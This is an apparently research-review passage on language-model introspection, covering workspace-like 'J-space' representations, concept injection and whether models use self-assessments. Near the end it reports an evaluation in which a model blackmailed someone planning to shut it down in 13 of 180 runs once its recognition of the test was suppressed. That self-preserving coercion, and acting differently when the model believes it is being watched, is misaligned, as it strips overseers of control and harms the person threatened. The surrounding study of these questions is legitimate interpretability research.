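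| Spanish to French | Name the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Spanish to French | Continue the Spanish passage | The text continues in Spanish |

The spider example shows that these representations contribute to reasoning as well as to reports, since neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider". In 50 similar problems, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that it did not work only because the direction for the intermediate concept included part of the final answer.

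In tests of verbal report, the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's activations. But swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 5 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions, the model could still classify text and answer many factual questions, but its accuracy on problems with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression.

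These properties resemble those that global workspace theory attributes to widely shared information in the brain. The France and China example is the most relevant to coordination. A process that retrieves capitals and one that retrieves languages can both use the same representation of the country, so neither needs a model of the other. The J-space is like the map on Ismael's ship, which coordinates the crew without representing them. But the sharing is incomplete. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked on 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

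The J-space also has limited capacity. While the model read a list of unrelated words, its J-space typically held about six of them in total across the relevant layers. When a list of animals changed to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals. The model could hold two concepts at once on request, but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. Several goals that needed this space could therefore interfere with one another, even if each process could use the same format.

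Most representations in the J-space are not metarepresentations, because a representation of France, for example, is about a country rather than another representation. The swaps also don't test whether concepts in the J-space come with the confidence estimates that Shea and Frith think a workspace needs. Gurnee and colleagues add that the model lacks some features that workspace theory attributes to the brain, such as clearly separate processors and signals that travel back to them. Their method mainly covers concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

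The J-space helps to explain the injection experiments. When the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely guess was "elephant", which the lens had already found in its activity while it was reading the question. Injecting "lightning" into that activity instead led the model to report lightning. Disabling 1 per cent of the components that move information between positions, chosen because they relay J-space content, reduced reports of the injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random components did not reduce them. This is strong evidence that the reports depend on internal states, although a model can read out a stored concept without representing it as its own thought.

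Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, questioned the researchers during the work, and they note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that some of the findings came in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

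### What should count as introspection

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects that state to the report. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that determines how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can write a sentence and then correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. The judgement is causally connected to the setting because the setting influenced the sentence, which influenced the judgement.

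Song and colleagues replied that an outsider could make the same judgement from the text. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song's team asked models to write either "crazy" or "factual" sentences at various temperatures. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. A different model given the same prompt and text estimated the temperature just as well. Song and colleagues therefore require a model to obtain information about its internal states more reliably than an outside observer could.

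Song and colleagues also tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language. A model gives some strings of words a higher probability than others, and researchers can measure these probabilities without asking it anything. If its answers to questions about grammar came from examining this knowledge, they should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a similar model. The researchers found no such privileged access. A model may use extensive knowledge of grammar in its answers without having any special knowledge of itself.

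The results look quite different depending on which requirement one adopts.

| Result | Does the report depend on the internal state? | Does the model do better than an outsider? | Does it represent the state as its own state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Only through the text | No | No evidence |
| Knowledge of grammar | Unclear | No | No evidence |
| Short answers to imagined questions | Probably | Yes | No evidence |
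| Injected concepts | Yes, in successful trials | Yes, since the report comes before any revealing text | Disputed |

Defenders of introspection can accept Song's results and still cite the last two rows, because a failure to report temperature doesn't rule out access to other states. Lindsey also excludes the temperature case, because he requires the state to influence the report without passing through the model's written output. His successful examples meet that requirement, but they come from an artificial disturbance that models don't normally encounter.

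Sceptics can reply that better access doesn't require a self-model. A language model has a trivial advantage in simulating itself because it can run its own processing, whereas an outsider has to learn an approximation. A thermometer likewise has better access to its own temperature than a distant observer, without representing itself. Comparing the model with an outsider is a good test of where the information comes from, but not of whether the model represents it as information about itself.

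### Whether models use what they detect

A language model's estimate of its own ability is useful for regulation only if it changes what the model does. Suppose the hospital robot's planner scores 1 point for a correct answer, loses 2 for a wrong one and scores 0 for asking a porter instead. If its chance of being right is p, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when p is above two thirds.

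Suppose that p is 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.5 on the rest. Answering everything earns an average of 0.1 points, while asking for help on the harder half earns 0.35. An estimate of 0.7 on every question would be right on average but would lead the planner to answer everything. Estimates of 0.95 and 0.75 would rank the questions correctly, but the planner would still answer all of them. So the estimates have to distinguish between questions and also be on the right scale.

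Binder and colleagues report that several earlier studies found that models have some ability to predict whether they will answer questions correctly, including unfamiliar questions. Those studies did not test whether models used the predictions to decline questions or ask for help. Accurate predictions also may not require self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict when a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would influence its answer. Llama's predictions were right 74.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5 per cent of the time. A designer could therefore use an outside model just as well to decide which of Llama's answers to check.

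Internal assessments can also guide choices. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a record of choices between A and B, told it whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. Its J-space contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the choice. An internal representation of a strategy therefore regulated the choice, but the prompt supplied the evaluation, so the model did not have to estimate its own ability.

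A signal of trouble can also appear without any useful effect. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, yet the model still argued for the option in 88 per cent of cases. When they made it begin with a factual error or attribute an obviously wrong preference to another person, the "BUT" signal was weaker, but the model argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time. The signal's strength therefore didn't predict when the model would correct itself.

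When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in its J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 per cent of these trials, compared with 17 per cent for a version of the model without later training, and on none when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model's assessment of its own thinking, but acknowledge that the instruction alone, rather than the failure to follow it, may have produced them.

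Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before that point. The judgement therefore depended partly on the model's earlier internal activity, not just on whether the word suited the conversation. Checking that activity could help a model disown an error that someone else introduced, but the experiment also shows that disturbing the activity can make the model accept such an error.

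How a model represents its situation can affect whether it behaves safely. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone who planned to shut it down. Its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore restrained the model in some cases, though it usually refused on ethical grounds even without that recognition.

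A training method in the same paper provides the clearest evidence that reflection can improve outcomes. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and asked it questions such as what the most honest action would be. They trained it to give reflections based on Anthropic's written principles, but did not train its behaviour on the tasks. Its behaviour still improved when nobody interrupted it, and its J-space contained more words such as "honest" and "ethical". Suppressing these representations largely removed the improvement.

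That ablation shows that the new representations helped to regulate behaviour, but they concern ethical principles, which a model can apply with little information about itself. A similar experiment could test representations of ability by training a model to explain, when interrupted, where it was likely to fail. Researchers could then measure whether it asked for help more often on tasks it would otherwise get wrong, and whether a fixed rule, such as asking for help on every long task, worked as well.
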